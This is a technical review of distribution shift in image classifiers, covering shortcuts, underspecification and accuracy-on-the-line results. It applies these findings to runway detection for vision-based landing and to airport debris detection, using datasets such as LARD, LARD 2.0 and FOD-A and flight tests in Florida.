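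A network can even score better on an i.i.d. test by using a shortcut. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues describe a network for skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on more than the photograph, so a network would have to use them to get the best possible test score. But photographs taken before a doctor examines the patient don't have these marks. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) finds the same pattern in simpler models, where using a feature that is only correlated with the real cause can lower the test error, but not once the two become independent.

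Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed mathematically that standard training leads linear classifiers to take shortcuts even on easy tasks, where one would expect them to learn the proper features. According to *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), reliance on features such as texture and background is common across benchmarks.

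### Equal scores, different detectors

The skin network's shortcut improved its test score. D'Amour and colleagues argue that failures often have a different cause, underspecified training, which can produce many different networks with equally good test scores. If every bolt in the data has a shadow, a detector that uses the bolt's outline may score the same as one that uses the shadow, and chance details of training determine which one the engineers get.

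The simplest example in D'Amour and colleagues' paper is an epidemic. In its early weeks, the number of infected people grows exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives a rate of 0.3, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10. Such pairs produce the same early growth, yet the paper shows that models fitted equally well to early case numbers can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

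For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pre-trained on a much bigger collection of photographs. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

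| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The scores of the fifty copies of ResNet-50 varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on standard ones. A copy's score on standard images did not reliably predict its score on corrupted images, so choosing the copy with the best standard score would have been little better than choosing one at random.

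The spread between the copies is still small compared with the fall in performance. All fifty did badly on pixelated images, so most of the loss comes from something they share. Underspecification matters more when engineers interpret a shifted test, because a result for one trained network may not hold for the next one trained the same way. If a company retrains its runway detector with a few new airports, it should repeat the tests in rain and at night, even if the score on the ordinary test has not changed.

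D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect when the camera changed. They trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal images from four types of camera. The copies' results varied more on a fifth type, absent from training, than on the standard test set. Two copies whose confidence was about equally reliable on the four familiar types differed markedly in reliability on the fifth. Only 287 images came from the fifth type, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the difference.

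### When accuracy before and after a shift rises together

The best evidence that a good test score can still help predict performance in a new domain comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on images from the training distribution and on shifted ones. Plotting the two accuracies against each other often gave nearly a straight line. Most models did worse on the shifted images, but those that had been better before the shift were still better after it.

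The line is clearest on a probit scale, which stretches the values near 0 and 100%. The scale converts each accuracy to the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that share of a normal distribution lies, so 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. R² is the share of the variation in the new accuracies that the line accounts for.

| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| New ImageNet test set, collected in the same way | 0.996 |
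| Small photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.984 |
| Pose of computer-rendered objects, with new light and textures | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras at new sites, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 0.88 |
| Wildlife cameras at new sites, networks trained from scratch | 0.54 |
| Small photographs with random pixel noise | 0.44 |

Changing the size of a network, the length of training or the number of training images mostly moved models along the line rather than off it, so ordinary improvements carried over to the shifted images. The bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues doesn't predict this trend, as it only limits the gap between accuracy on the original and shifted images.

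Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model of why this happens. Two classes of points are scattered around two centres. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the scatter by γ, and also displaces the centres in a random direction. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to whichever direction a classifier uses, so the displacement hardly matters. The changes in distance and scatter affect all linear classifiers alike, multiplying their probit accuracy by about α/γ. If α/γ is 0.7, an accuracy of 95% becomes 87.5%, and 99% becomes 94.8%.

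In the model, the displacement is unrelated to what the classifiers learned, so the line should break when the two are related. A cloudy day is one such case, because it removes the shadows that some detectors depend on.

The results for the fifty copies of ResNet-50 are consistent with the line. Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracies covered a wide range, while the fifty copies were all within a few tenths of a point of 75.9%. A trend can be strong over a wide range and still be little use for ranking models with nearly equal scores. Engineers choosing between the last few candidates for a runway detector are usually comparing models that close.

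### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions to the trend. In one task, networks were trained to detect tumours in tissue slides, and the shifted images came from a hospital absent from training. Networks that were 95% accurate before the shift ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% after it. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Random pixel noise also gave a poor fit, but the fit improved from 0.44 to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs. It's hard to guess in advance that fog will preserve the trend and noise will not.

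*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collected further cases from published work, including one in which classifiers with higher accuracy on ordinary data did worse on a set of small photographs.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such sets systematically in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted images each one got right. They then used an algorithm to search for a large subset of those images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse.

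For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over all images but −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of them, so the remaining 23% must have produced the positive trend. For wildlife cameras, it was 0.89 over all images but −0.77 on a subset of about 16%. That subset included partly hidden animals and infrared shots. The other images, such as a daytime shot of a bobcat in the middle of the frame, resembled the training data.

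Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues measured the final correlation on models that were not used in the search, to answer the objection that searching thousands of images will always find some subset with the desired property. The result also held when these models had different architectures from those used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the hardest images showed almost none. The size of the effect depends on the dataset, though. For sketches of objects, even a subset of 8% of the images reached a correlation of only −0.33. It is often unclear what the selected images have in common, so an engineer could not easily have identified the dangerous group beforehand.

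In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) question what the line is evidence of. They derive conditions under which a shift tests for shortcuts, and show that accuracy before and after the shift should not have a strong positive correlation under those conditions. Most leading benchmarks show one anyway. In the 2026 conference version, they conclude that these benchmarks leave the harmful shortcuts intact, and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break them. Testing a detector at ten new airports would likewise miss its reliance on shadows if it were sunny at all of them.

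Large pretrained models may be less affected, but the evidence is mixed. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found positive correlations for vision-language models, which handle both images and text, even on the selected subsets. They warn against reading this as robustness, since the models may have trained on those images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on examples where shortcuts mislead. This improved their answers on new examples of that kind but worsened them on ordinary examples, which suggests the models may have relied on shortcuts to answer the ordinary ones.

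### What the trend can support in a safety argument

The trend can justify choosing one detector over another. If many detectors have followed the same line at several new airports, Miller and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect a line for similar shifts. The detector with the clearly higher test score is then probably the better choice. Miller and colleagues stress that such implications are conditional.

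The line relating accuracy before and after the shift cannot give an error rate for an airport where nobody has tested the detector. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) notes that a prediction requires the line's parameters as well as the old accuracy. If the line passes through zero on the probit scale, a detector with 99% accuracy before the shift has 95% after it with a slope of 0.7, and 76% with a slope of 0.3. Fitting the slope takes several detectors and labelled images from the new domain. Engineers who have such images can test the detector on them directly, and if the images are independent, Hoeffding's margin applies to the new domain.

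Some methods estimate the new accuracy from unlabelled images and the network's outputs. *ALSA* (2025) presents one with an average error below 10 points on every dataset, but says no method can guarantee correctness under all conditions. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they fail when the groups of images differ in a strong shortcut, which is when a warning would be most useful.

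A better test score also doesn't ensure that the system will recognise when an image is unfamiliar. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image classifiers and found that, above about 76% accuracy, the more accurate ones were very slightly worse at this.

Miller and colleagues tested no shifts involving runways or debris, although they mention parallel work that found similar trends in object detection. Moving to a new airport is probably most like moving to a new wildlife camera site or a new hospital with its own equipment, and those shifts produced some of the weakest trends.

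## How much accuracy do runway detectors lose under shift?

Real runway images are hard to obtain because someone has to fly an approach to take them. Most public measurements therefore use simulated images, and they best cover shifts from one simulator to another and from a simulator to a real camera. One detector from 2024 scored an average precision (AP) of 0.760 on simulated runways, 0.611 on ordinary footage of real landings and 0.413 on difficult footage. The causes of this drop are partly mundane, and later experiments separate some of them.

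### From simulated runways to real ones

Ducoffe and colleagues designed the first LARD dataset to test this step. Its training set has 14,433 images from Google Earth Studio, a tool that renders satellite photographs and terrain from any camera position. They show 32 runways at 16 airports, with about 450 images per runway. That number is a compromise, because thousands of images of one runway would be nearly alike and a few dozen would miss unusual combinations of distance and angle. Labelling takes little work, since a person marks a runway's corners once on the globe and their positions in every image are then calculated geometrically.

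The ODD covers approaches from 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) out, up to 4 degrees to either side. The runway must be fully visible and have the standard stripes, and the approach must be in daylight and clear weather.

For testing, LARD has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways at 40 airports that do not appear in the training set. It also has 103 frames from videos of real landings, which Ducoffe and colleagues labelled by hand and divided into ordinary cases, "edge cases" and frames of five runways that also appear in the training set. Those five runways let researchers compare images from different sources while keeping the runway the same. The edge cases include bad weather and poor light, according to Bougacha and colleagues, so they lie at least partly outside LARD's ODD.

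Even if all 103 real frames were independent, a miss rate measured on them would have a margin of error of 13 percentage points under Hoeffding's inequality. A score for edge cases alone would be even less certain.

*YOLO-RWY* (2024) describes a detector of the same name, built by changing the structure and training of a standard detector, YOLOv8n. Its developers trained it only on synthetic LARD images. AP here is averaged over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95, so a detector can find every runway and still score well below 1 because its boxes fit loosely. The table also gives the same trained network's scores on larger test images.

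| LARD test images | YOLOv8n, 640 pixels | YOLO-RWY, 640 pixels | YOLO-RWY, 1,280 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.754 | 0.760 | 0.785 |
| Real, ordinary | 0.586 | 0.611 | 0.744 |
| Real, difficult | 0.348 | 0.413 | 0.517 |

Many of the real frames are 3,840 pixels wide. At an input size of 640 pixels, they shrink sixfold, and a distant runway 60 pixels wide becomes 10 pixels wide. Doubling the input size without retraining cut the accuracy gap between synthetic and ordinary real images from 0.149 to 0.041. Much of the apparent loss on ordinary footage therefore came from shrinking the frames. On difficult footage, the gap only fell from 0.347 to 0.268, so most of that loss must have other causes.

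Also training at 1,280 pixels raised the synthetic score further, to 0.848, but the score on ordinary real images hardly changed (0.750) and the score on difficult ones dropped to 0.489. The developers suspect the model overfitted to the synthetic images.

Distance also affects accuracy. On ordinary real images taken 80 to 160 seconds before landing, YOLO-RWY's AP was 683% higher than YOLOv8n's. Since AP cannot exceed 1, YOLOv8n must have scored below 0.13. An airliner approaching at 140 knots is then at least 5.8 kilometres from the runway, slightly beyond the greatest distance in the training set.

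The developers also compared variants of the network, and synthetic scores poorly predicted which would do best on real images. One module for combining features at different scales gave the largest synthetic gain of those compared but lowered the score on every real test set. Five of the seven alternative attention modules, which weight some parts of an image more heavily than others, also lowered every real score, although their synthetic scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. These results show that Miller and colleagues' trend can fail to rank nearly equal candidates in runway detection.

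### The same approach in five simulators

Synthetic and real footage differ in many ways at once, including the camera, the airports, the weather and how people drew the labels. LARD 2.0 allows a more controlled comparison because it renders the same scenarios in three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator). Bougacha and colleagues wrote each scenario as a file that lists the airport, the aircraft's pose, the date and the time.

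The programs differ by a few metres in where they place the same runway, which is enough to make a label inaccurate. Bougacha and colleagues therefore measured the positions of the runway ends separately in each program. They put a virtual camera directly above each end, used a small detector to find the painted stripes, and converted the corner pixels into coordinates. Without this step, a fall in AP between programs could have come from misplaced labels.

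They began with the world's 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 with usable imagery. For each of about 980 runways, they drew 30 random poses inside the ODD, ten in each of three distance ranges. About 110,000 images remained after they removed faulty ones, such as those with the camera inside a hillside or with heavily degraded runway markings. Removing these images probably makes the test easier than real operation, because some real runways have worn markings. The airports are split about evenly between the training and test sets.

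Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven copies of the YOLOv11 detector with the same settings. Five were trained on images from a single program, five on images from all but one, and one on images from all five. The copy trained on all five had the best average score over the whole test set, and the copy trained only on X-Plane had the worst. The X-Plane copy did well on X-Plane images of new airports but poorly on images from every other program.

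X-Plane draws runways as three-dimensional models with its own surface textures, while the globes show photographs of the actual pavement. Bougacha and colleagues conclude that the network overfitted to X-Plane's models and textures. For example, if a simulator covers many runways with the same few asphalt patterns, a network can find runways by those patterns, which is a shortcut of the kind described in the previous section. Testing on separate airports doesn't expose the shortcut, because the same patterns appear there too. A shortage of images is an unlikely explanation, since X-Plane supplied 25,550 images and Google Earth 22,762, according to figures the team presented at a 2025 conference.

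In the other results, detectors did better on programs similar to the one they were trained on. ArcGIS and Bing Maps both lay flat satellite photographs over the terrain, and a detector trained on either did reasonably well on the other but less well on Google Earth and Flight Simulator. Google Earth adds three-dimensional buildings to its satellite photographs, and the detector trained on it did better than the other single-source detectors on most of the remaining programs.

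Training on all five programs uses about five times as many images as training on one, which may explain part of its advantage. The experiment did not control for this. Variety probably helps too, because leaving out any one program lowered the average score. The only exception among the individual comparisons was on Flight Simulator images, where the detector trained without Google Earth did better than the one trained on all five programs.

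The X-Plane result also matters for two other public runway datasets, BARS and RLD, which Bougacha and colleagues note come entirely or mainly from X-Plane. A high score on either may be weak evidence of accuracy on images from another source, let alone a real camera. In their 2025 presentation, Bougacha and colleagues took a detector trained on images from all five programs and ran it on a cockpit video of a landing in Lanzarote, an airport missing from the dataset. The demonstration covered one runway in sunshine, and they gave no score.

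### Just outside the design domain

LARD 2.0 also includes a test at the edge of the ODD. A runway counts as "Extended ODD" if the aircraft's position or orientation relative to it is beyond the normal limits but within twice those limits. The test images contain 53,610 runways inside the ODD and 8,178 in the Extended ODD.

Bougacha and colleagues trained two copies of the detector YOLOv8. Only runways inside the ODD counted as correct answers for the inside-only detector, while the wider detector's correct answers also included runways in the outer band. The scores are again averages over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

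| Measure | Inside-only detector | Wider detector |
|---|---|---|
| AP, only runways inside the ODD count | 0.697 | 0.627 |
| AP, runways in the outer band count too | 0.650 | 0.694 |
| Extended metric (e-mAP) | 0.688 | 0.698 |
| Outer-band runways found, of 8,178 | 4,632 (57%) | 7,808 (95%) |

The wider detector lost 7 points on the strict score, mostly because that score treats correctly marked runways in the outer band as false alarms. Counting these detections as correct raised its AP to 0.694, about the same as the inside-only detector achieved on its own task.

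Bougacha and colleagues introduced the extended metric to make such comparisons fairer. Let I be the set of runways inside the ODD, and let J be any selection of runways from the outer band. Then

e-mAP = max over J of AP(I ∪ J),

where AP(I ∪ J) is the average precision when the runways in I and J count as the correct answers. If the detector misses a runway in the outer band, leaving it out of J removes the miss. If the detector finds one, putting it into J turns a false alarm into a correct detection. The metric thus forgives both. It still penalises a missed runway inside the ODD, a badly fitting box, and a taxiway that the detector takes for a runway.

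J may be empty, so e-mAP as defined can never be lower than strict AP. But the inside-only detector has a published e-mAP of 0.688 and a strict AP of 0.697. The calculation apparently counted every outer-band runway the detector found instead of using the best selection, since it used 58,242 correct answers, the sum of 53,610 and 4,632. If e-mAP were calculated as defined, the inside-only detector would score at least 0.697, and the wider detector's small lead might disappear.

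Bougacha and colleagues interpret the 4,632 detections as a sign that the inside-only detector generalises fairly well beyond its training. The number can also be read as a failure, because the detector marked more than half of the outer-band runways despite being trained not to. The training images contained such runways without labels, so training penalised the detector for marking them. For the same reason, its 3,546 misses do not show that it cannot recognise a runway from an unusual angle.

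Which behaviour is better depends on the use. If the aircraft has drifted off course, the pilot needs the detector to keep finding the runway. But at an airport with parallel runways, the runway in the outer band may be the one next to the intended runway, and an extra bounding box there makes later stages more likely to select the wrong runway.

### Real approaches to unfamiliar airports

Airbus's collection of real approach images is much larger than LARD's. In *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026) trained detectors on 6,730 of these images, from 230 approaches to 95 airports, and tested them on 683 images from 38 approaches to ten other airports. The images cover day and night, varied weather, and distances from 6 kilometres before the runway's near end to 1 kilometre past it.

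They did not use LARD, because every runway in it is fully visible. On a real approach, the runway's near corners leave the picture shortly before landing, while its sides remain in view. This shift happens predictably on every flight, and testing on LARD alone cannot measure it.

A program that calculates the aircraft's pose needs at least three runway corners or lines. Fritsch and colleagues measured how often a detector located that many with reasonable accuracy. A detector that looked only for corners did so in 71.3% of the test images. Only 77.7% of the images showed at least three corners, so most of the failures were unavoidable for that design. A detector that also looked for the runway's edges and centreline located enough corners or lines in 99.3% of the images.

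Three features are not always enough to calculate a pose. For example, the two sides and centreline of a runway do not determine how far away it is. Fritsch and colleagues did not calculate poses, so the 99.3% does not measure landing accuracy. It also does not measure a loss under shift, because there is no matching score for airports in the training set. It does show that a detector trained on real images can supply usable features at ten unfamiliar airports, which is better evidence than a simulator result.

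### Eighteen approaches in Florida

The most detailed public account of a runway detector in flight is still by Balduzzi and colleagues. On 31 March 2021, Daedalean's system flew twice along Florida's Atlantic coast in a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing. A pilot flew the aircraft while FAA staff watched the guidance on a screen. Only some of the runways were in the training data.

| Runway | Approaches in training data | Conditions | Test approaches | Result |
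|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | clear, early afternoon | 4 | guidance on all, with brief interruptions in sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | 0 | clear, early afternoon | 4 | guidance on two, none on two |
| Vero Beach 12R | 0 | low sun, glare | 3 | guidance on all |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | around and after sunset | 7 | guidance on all, starting later as the light faded |

Each flight also ended with a landing at Melbourne. The system worked during the first landing, which had a steep 8-degree descent, but never found the runway during the second, which took place in near darkness.

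The interruptions in sharp turns occurred because the computer was too slow to run the runway-finding network more than once every 1.4 seconds. Between runs, the software estimated where the runway had moved in the image, and during hard manoeuvres the estimate was sometimes wrong. The system recovered within a few seconds.

On the two failed approaches to Vero Beach 12L, the network detected more than one runway, and a parallel runway came into view first. The software never identified the right one, so its estimates became very uncertain and it withheld guidance, which is the safer way to fail. The cause was an airport layout that the software handled badly, although the runway was also new to the network. Balduzzi and colleagues propose letting the pilot choose the runway on the screen, but an aircraft without a pilot would need another solution.

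Darkness caused the failure at Melbourne. The FAA's pilots could still see the runway, but the camera had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, so its images were darker than the view from the cockpit. The conditions were well outside the system's daytime ODD, but the system had also worked after sunset at Sebastian shortly before. On the first of the seven approaches there, it began guidance 1.4 nautical miles out. That distance shrank as the light faded but never fell below 1 nautical mile. Performance declined over an hour or so, with no abrupt change at the ODD boundary.

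Between airports, the system also briefly mistook a river with two bridges for a runway, apparently because the bridges looked like the ends of a runway. The component for detecting out-of-distribution images was unfinished, and Daedalean had switched it off for the flights.

On the approaches that went well, the system's accuracy was useful but not precise. On the first of these, it stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the time. That is about 24 metres of height at the start of guidance and 8 metres at 0.3 nautical miles, where the system is supposed to hand over. The GPS had an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres, so the flights could not have confirmed a much smaller error.

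The system gave guidance on five of the seven approaches to runways that were not in its training data. This is encouraging, given the network's large errors on new runways in the validation images. But both new runways belong to one airport, on the same coast as some of the training runways. The sample of eighteen approaches is also so small that even if all had gone perfectly, the failure rate could still have been as high as 15%, at 95% confidence.

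AP measures detection in single images, so several of these problems would not appear in the score. The lost runway in a sharp turn came from timing, the failure at Vero Beach came from choosing between correct detections, and the distance error described earlier came from a wrong width in the database.

Vision systems have also flown on larger or faster aircraft. Airbus' ATTOL project ended in 2020 with landings by an A350 airliner at Toulouse, according to Georgia Tech's *The June test of the Wayfinder software was first-ever automated taxi, take-off* (2020). Acubed had supplied a neural network that found the runway and located the aircraft relative to it. Daedalean has since moved to a small jet, as AINonline's *Eclipse Flight Tests Daedalean Visual Awareness System* (2024) describes. A certified version would have two cameras in the nose and one on each wingtip. New camera positions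 are a covariate shift, so the results from the Cessna would not automatically apply.

### Rain, snow, fog and glare

There is much less evidence on weather. Bougacha and colleagues kept LARD's good-weather rule in LARD 2.0 partly because some of the five programs cannot simulate night or bad weather. They plan to use the flight simulators to vary clouds, light and season. The public flight evidence on glare is a handful of approaches in Florida, which Daedalean's system handled.

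*Vision-Language Modeling with Regularized Spatial Transformer Networks for All Weather Crosswind Landing* (2024) presents a dataset with simulated rain, fog and snow at Atlanta's main airport, with 6,340 video frames for each, all set at the same time of day. It also describes a network trained to remove weather effects from images before detection. However, its main results show how performance depends on image tilt, which imitates a crosswind landing, and do not compare weather conditions.

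Tilt sharply reduced the accuracy of a detector trained on upright images to find the runway's centreline, markings and number. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, its mAP fell from 0.99 on upright images to 0.67 at 5 degrees of tilt and 0.10 at 10 degrees. Adding a network that straightens the image before detection raised the mAP at 10 degrees to 0.79. LARD 2.0's ODD allows 10 degrees of roll even on the last part of the approach, so that much tilt would be normal operation for a detector built to that ODD.

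Some of the fall in accuracy may come from the shape of the boxes. A vertical line 4 pixels wide and 200 pixels long fits into a box 4 pixels wide. If the line tilts by 3 degrees, it needs a box about 14 pixels wide. A detector that still returns a narrow box then fails the IoU requirement, even though it has found the line. The effect should be smaller for a whole runway, which is wider.

The closest careful measurement of fog's effect comes from ground-based cameras that detect drones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) added synthetic fog at ten levels of severity to the same footage. AP, averaged over IoU thresholds, fell by 96% from clear air to the thickest fog, with most of the loss between light and moderate fog. A drone is a small object against the sky, so these numbers do not transfer to runways. But if runway detectors behave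 similarly, testing them only in clear air and at one fog level could easily miss the range of visibility in which accuracy falls sharply. The Florida flights took place in clear air, so they did not test the 4-kilometre visibility limit in Daedalean's ODD.

Other work covers related shifts. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025), an Airbus study discussed in a later section, addresses the shift from day to night. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies runtime monitors to vision-based landing, where artificially corrupted images are a common test.

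Measuring the loss properly would require testing a single detector on real approaches to both familiar and unfamiliar airports, with separate scores for rain, snow, fog, glare and night, and measuring the error in the aircraft's estimated position as well as in the bounding boxes. None of the studies above does all of this. Airbus' collection comes closest, but Fritsch and colleagues report a single score for all conditions and say that night scenes are underrepresented in training. Separate scores would also require many more flights. If the 38 test approaches were spread evenly over those five conditions, each would have about eight, and eight approaches without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of 31%.

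## How well do debris detectors work on objects and pavements they have not seen?

Runways look alike because airports build and paint them to common standards. Debris has no standard appearance, because ordinary objects such as wrenches become debris when they are left on a runway. No dataset can include everything that might end up there, so debris detectors routinely face semantic shift, meaning kinds of object that were absent from their training data. Debris is also small, and it is so rare that researchers usually place objects on the pavement themselves and photograph them.

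Detectors trained on labelled debris are more prone to miss kinds of objects that were absent from their training images, while detectors trained on clean pavement are more prone to raise false alarms on kinds of pavement they have not seen.

### How FOD-A was made

Munyer and colleagues took the images in FOD-A from videos, each filmed in one kind of light and weather. Every frame has its video's labels for light and for weather (wet or dry). A program reduced each video from about 60 frames per second to 15. A person then drew boxes on about every tenth frame, software added boxes to the frames in between, and the person corrected the result. The light labels are "bright" for 17,012 objects, "dim" for 12,464 and "dark" for 4,387.

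This is an efficient way to produce over 30,000 labels, but the images vary much less than one would expect from that many labels. At 15 frames per second, 34,000 frames are about 38 minutes of video, an average of just over a minute for each of the 31 categories.

Munyer and colleagues also shrank the images from up to 4K resolution to 400 by 400 pixels. A bolt six pixels wide in an image 4,000 pixels wide would then be less than one pixel wide, so a detector trained on the smaller images can only learn from objects that were fairly large in the original frame.

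The weather labels would allow a simple test of covariate shift, in which a detector is trained on dry pavement and tested on wet. Munyer and colleagues instead trained a network to tell wet images from dry ones, and it soon did so almost perfectly on validation images. This suggests, by the reasoning of Ben-David and colleagues, that the wet and dry images have very different distributions. But each video has only one weather label, so the network may have learned to recognise individual videos rather than wet pavement.

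A high score on FOD-A's test images shows that a detector can find the dataset's objects on the dataset's pavements. This is a useful minimum, because a detector that fails this test is unlikely to do better at an airport. The score doesn't measure how often the detector raises false alarms on an empty runway, because every image in FOD-A contains debris.

### What a score of 89% measures

Yellakara and Surapu (2026), in *AI-Powered Runway Safety*, trained the YOLO11 detector on FOD-A and some images of their own, and report an mAP of 89.28%. They used 75% of the images for training, 15% for validation and 10% for testing, with the same mix of object classes in each, and state that this prevents data leakage.

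Equal class shares do not prevent leakage between neighbouring video frames. If a program assigns 75% of individual frames to training at random, about 94% of test frames have a near-copy in the training set, taken a fifteenth of a second earlier or later. Yellakara and Surapu thinned out the most common classes, which removes some of these near-copies. However, they do not report separating the training and test sets by video, object, pavement or airport, so the same wrench on the same slab of concrete may appear in both.

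Yellakara and Surapu added their own images to help the detector in new environments, but they added only 792 to a set of 30,659. About 79 of these were among the 2,737 test images, so the detector could do badly on most of them without much effect on the overall score. Its mAP was 88.88% when trained on the original dataset and 89.28% when trained on the final one. The final dataset also had fewer images of common classes and added altered copies of images from rare ones, so the gain cannot be attributed to the new images alone. The gain is also too small to interpret without knowing how much the score varies between training runs.

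Yellakara and Surapu acknowledge that their data only partly covers real conditions and that small debris remains difficult to detect. Their result is good evidence that a current detector can learn the 31 categories, but it does not show how well the detector would work on other kinds of debris or at another airport.

*Improved Dab-Deformable Model for Runway Foreign Object Debris Detection* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset collected with cameras installed at Urumqi Airport in China. These images are closer to real use than handheld videos, but they too come from a single airport.

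### Detectors without a fixed list of objects

A standard detector has a closed vocabulary: its object categories are fixed during training. *YOLOE-26* (2026) describes this as a serious limitation where new kinds of object keep appearing, and combines a fast detector with an open vocabulary. Open-vocabulary detectors learn from images paired with text. They compare each region of an image with a written phrase, so a user can add a category such as "luggage tag" without collecting photographs of luggage tags.

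This helps with objects that someone thought to name. An airport would still need a phrase for an unexpected piece of twisted metal, and "debris" is difficult to match because it describes an object's location more than its appearance. *YOLOE-26* covers general object detection, so its results do not establish how well the approach works on a six-pixel bolt.

*Intelligent Detection and Description of Foreign Object Debris* (2025) applies general-purpose models to airport debris. It combines detection with Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects of any kind, and describes the debris in writing. The system is too slow for strict real-time video, though that may matter little for a runway inspected a few times a day.

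### Learning what clean pavement looks like

Munyer, Brinkman and colleagues (2022), in *Foreign Object Debris Detection for Airport Pavement Images based on Self-supervised Localization*, avoid the list of objects altogether. Their network trains only on clean pavement, and whatever it cannot reproduce counts as possible debris. The method has four steps:

1. A drone films clean runways and taxiways from a height of 30 feet (9 metres), at which each pixel covers about 2.5 millimetres. Software cuts every frame into 32 square patches of 448 by 448 pixels. Videos from 60 and 140 feet had lost too much detail.
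2. An autoencoder trains on 81,185 clean images. This is a network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds it. Training reduces the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.
3. The autoencoder then rebuilds a new patch that may contain debris. It has only learned to rebuild pavement, so a bolt should come out blurred or missing. Subtracting the rebuilt patch from the original leaves large differences where the bolt is.
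4. Software picks a threshold that separates large differences from small ones, and draws a box around the pixels above it. A second network, trained on FOD-A, can then name the object or mark it as unknown.

The autoencoder must reconstruct the pavement well but not the debris, and it did this with three layers of compression. With two layers, it also reconstructed the debris, so nothing stood out. With four, it reconstructed even the pavement badly.

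The best version found the debris in 82.7% of cases, counting a box as correct if its IoU was at least 0.3. This threshold is low, but that does little harm for debris because staff only need to know where to look. Munyer and colleagues report 79.6% for SSD and 66.7% for YOLO, two detectors trained on labelled debris. The lead of 3.1 percentage points over SSD could easily be due to chance, because Hoeffding's margin for the 447 test patches is 6.4 points even if the patches are all independent.

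The score is also somewhat optimistic. Only the test patches had labelled debris, so Munyer and colleagues must have used them to choose the best autoencoder. They chose the IoU requirement, too, after plotting the detection rate at different values.

They report no false-alarm rate, and all 447 patches contained debris. They set the detection threshold with Otsu's method, which divides the pixels of an image into the two groups that differ most clearly. It will do this for a clean patch too, and flag whichever cracks or stains the autoencoder rebuilt worst. Unless a further rule discards weak differences, almost every clean patch would produce an alarm.

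### Does the method carry over to a new airport?

Munyer and colleagues state that their method can generalise to new airports because it needs no labels and does not store pictures of a particular runway, unlike an older method that subtracts a stored photograph of the same spot. But all their training and test images come from one local airport, so they did not test whether it generalises to others.

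The argument is also weak because a method that needs no labels from a new airport may still need images from it. The autoencoder flags whatever differs from the pavement it was trained on, and a kind of tar repair missing from the training images may differ as much as a bolt does. Training on clean pavement therefore requires developers to anticipate every kind of pavement instead of every kind of debris.

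The most informative test of this approach comes from the FAA. Shaffer, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Small Unmanned Aircraft-Based Foreign Object Debris Detection on Airport Surfaces*, flew drones over two New Jersey airports, Cape May County and Atlantic City International. They first tried a network that rebuilds images, as Munyer and colleagues' does, but it reproduced the debris along with the pavement. They switched to FastFlow, software for finding defects in manufactured parts. It describes each small crop of an image by a set of features and flags crops whose features are far from those of clean pavement.

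FastFlow was trained without any examples of debris, but it found 173 of 180 test objects (96%), including every wrench, fuel cap and golf ball. It found 12 of the 15 lug nuts and 12 of the 15 distorted metal strips. The strips were up to 20 centimetres long, about half the length of the one that cut Concorde's tyre.

The counting was generous. A single flagged pixel on an object counted as a detection, and the team left out five of the 80 objects at Atlantic City because they fell into gaps between the drone's photographs. FastFlow found 73 of the 75 photographed objects, or 91% of the 80 on the runway.

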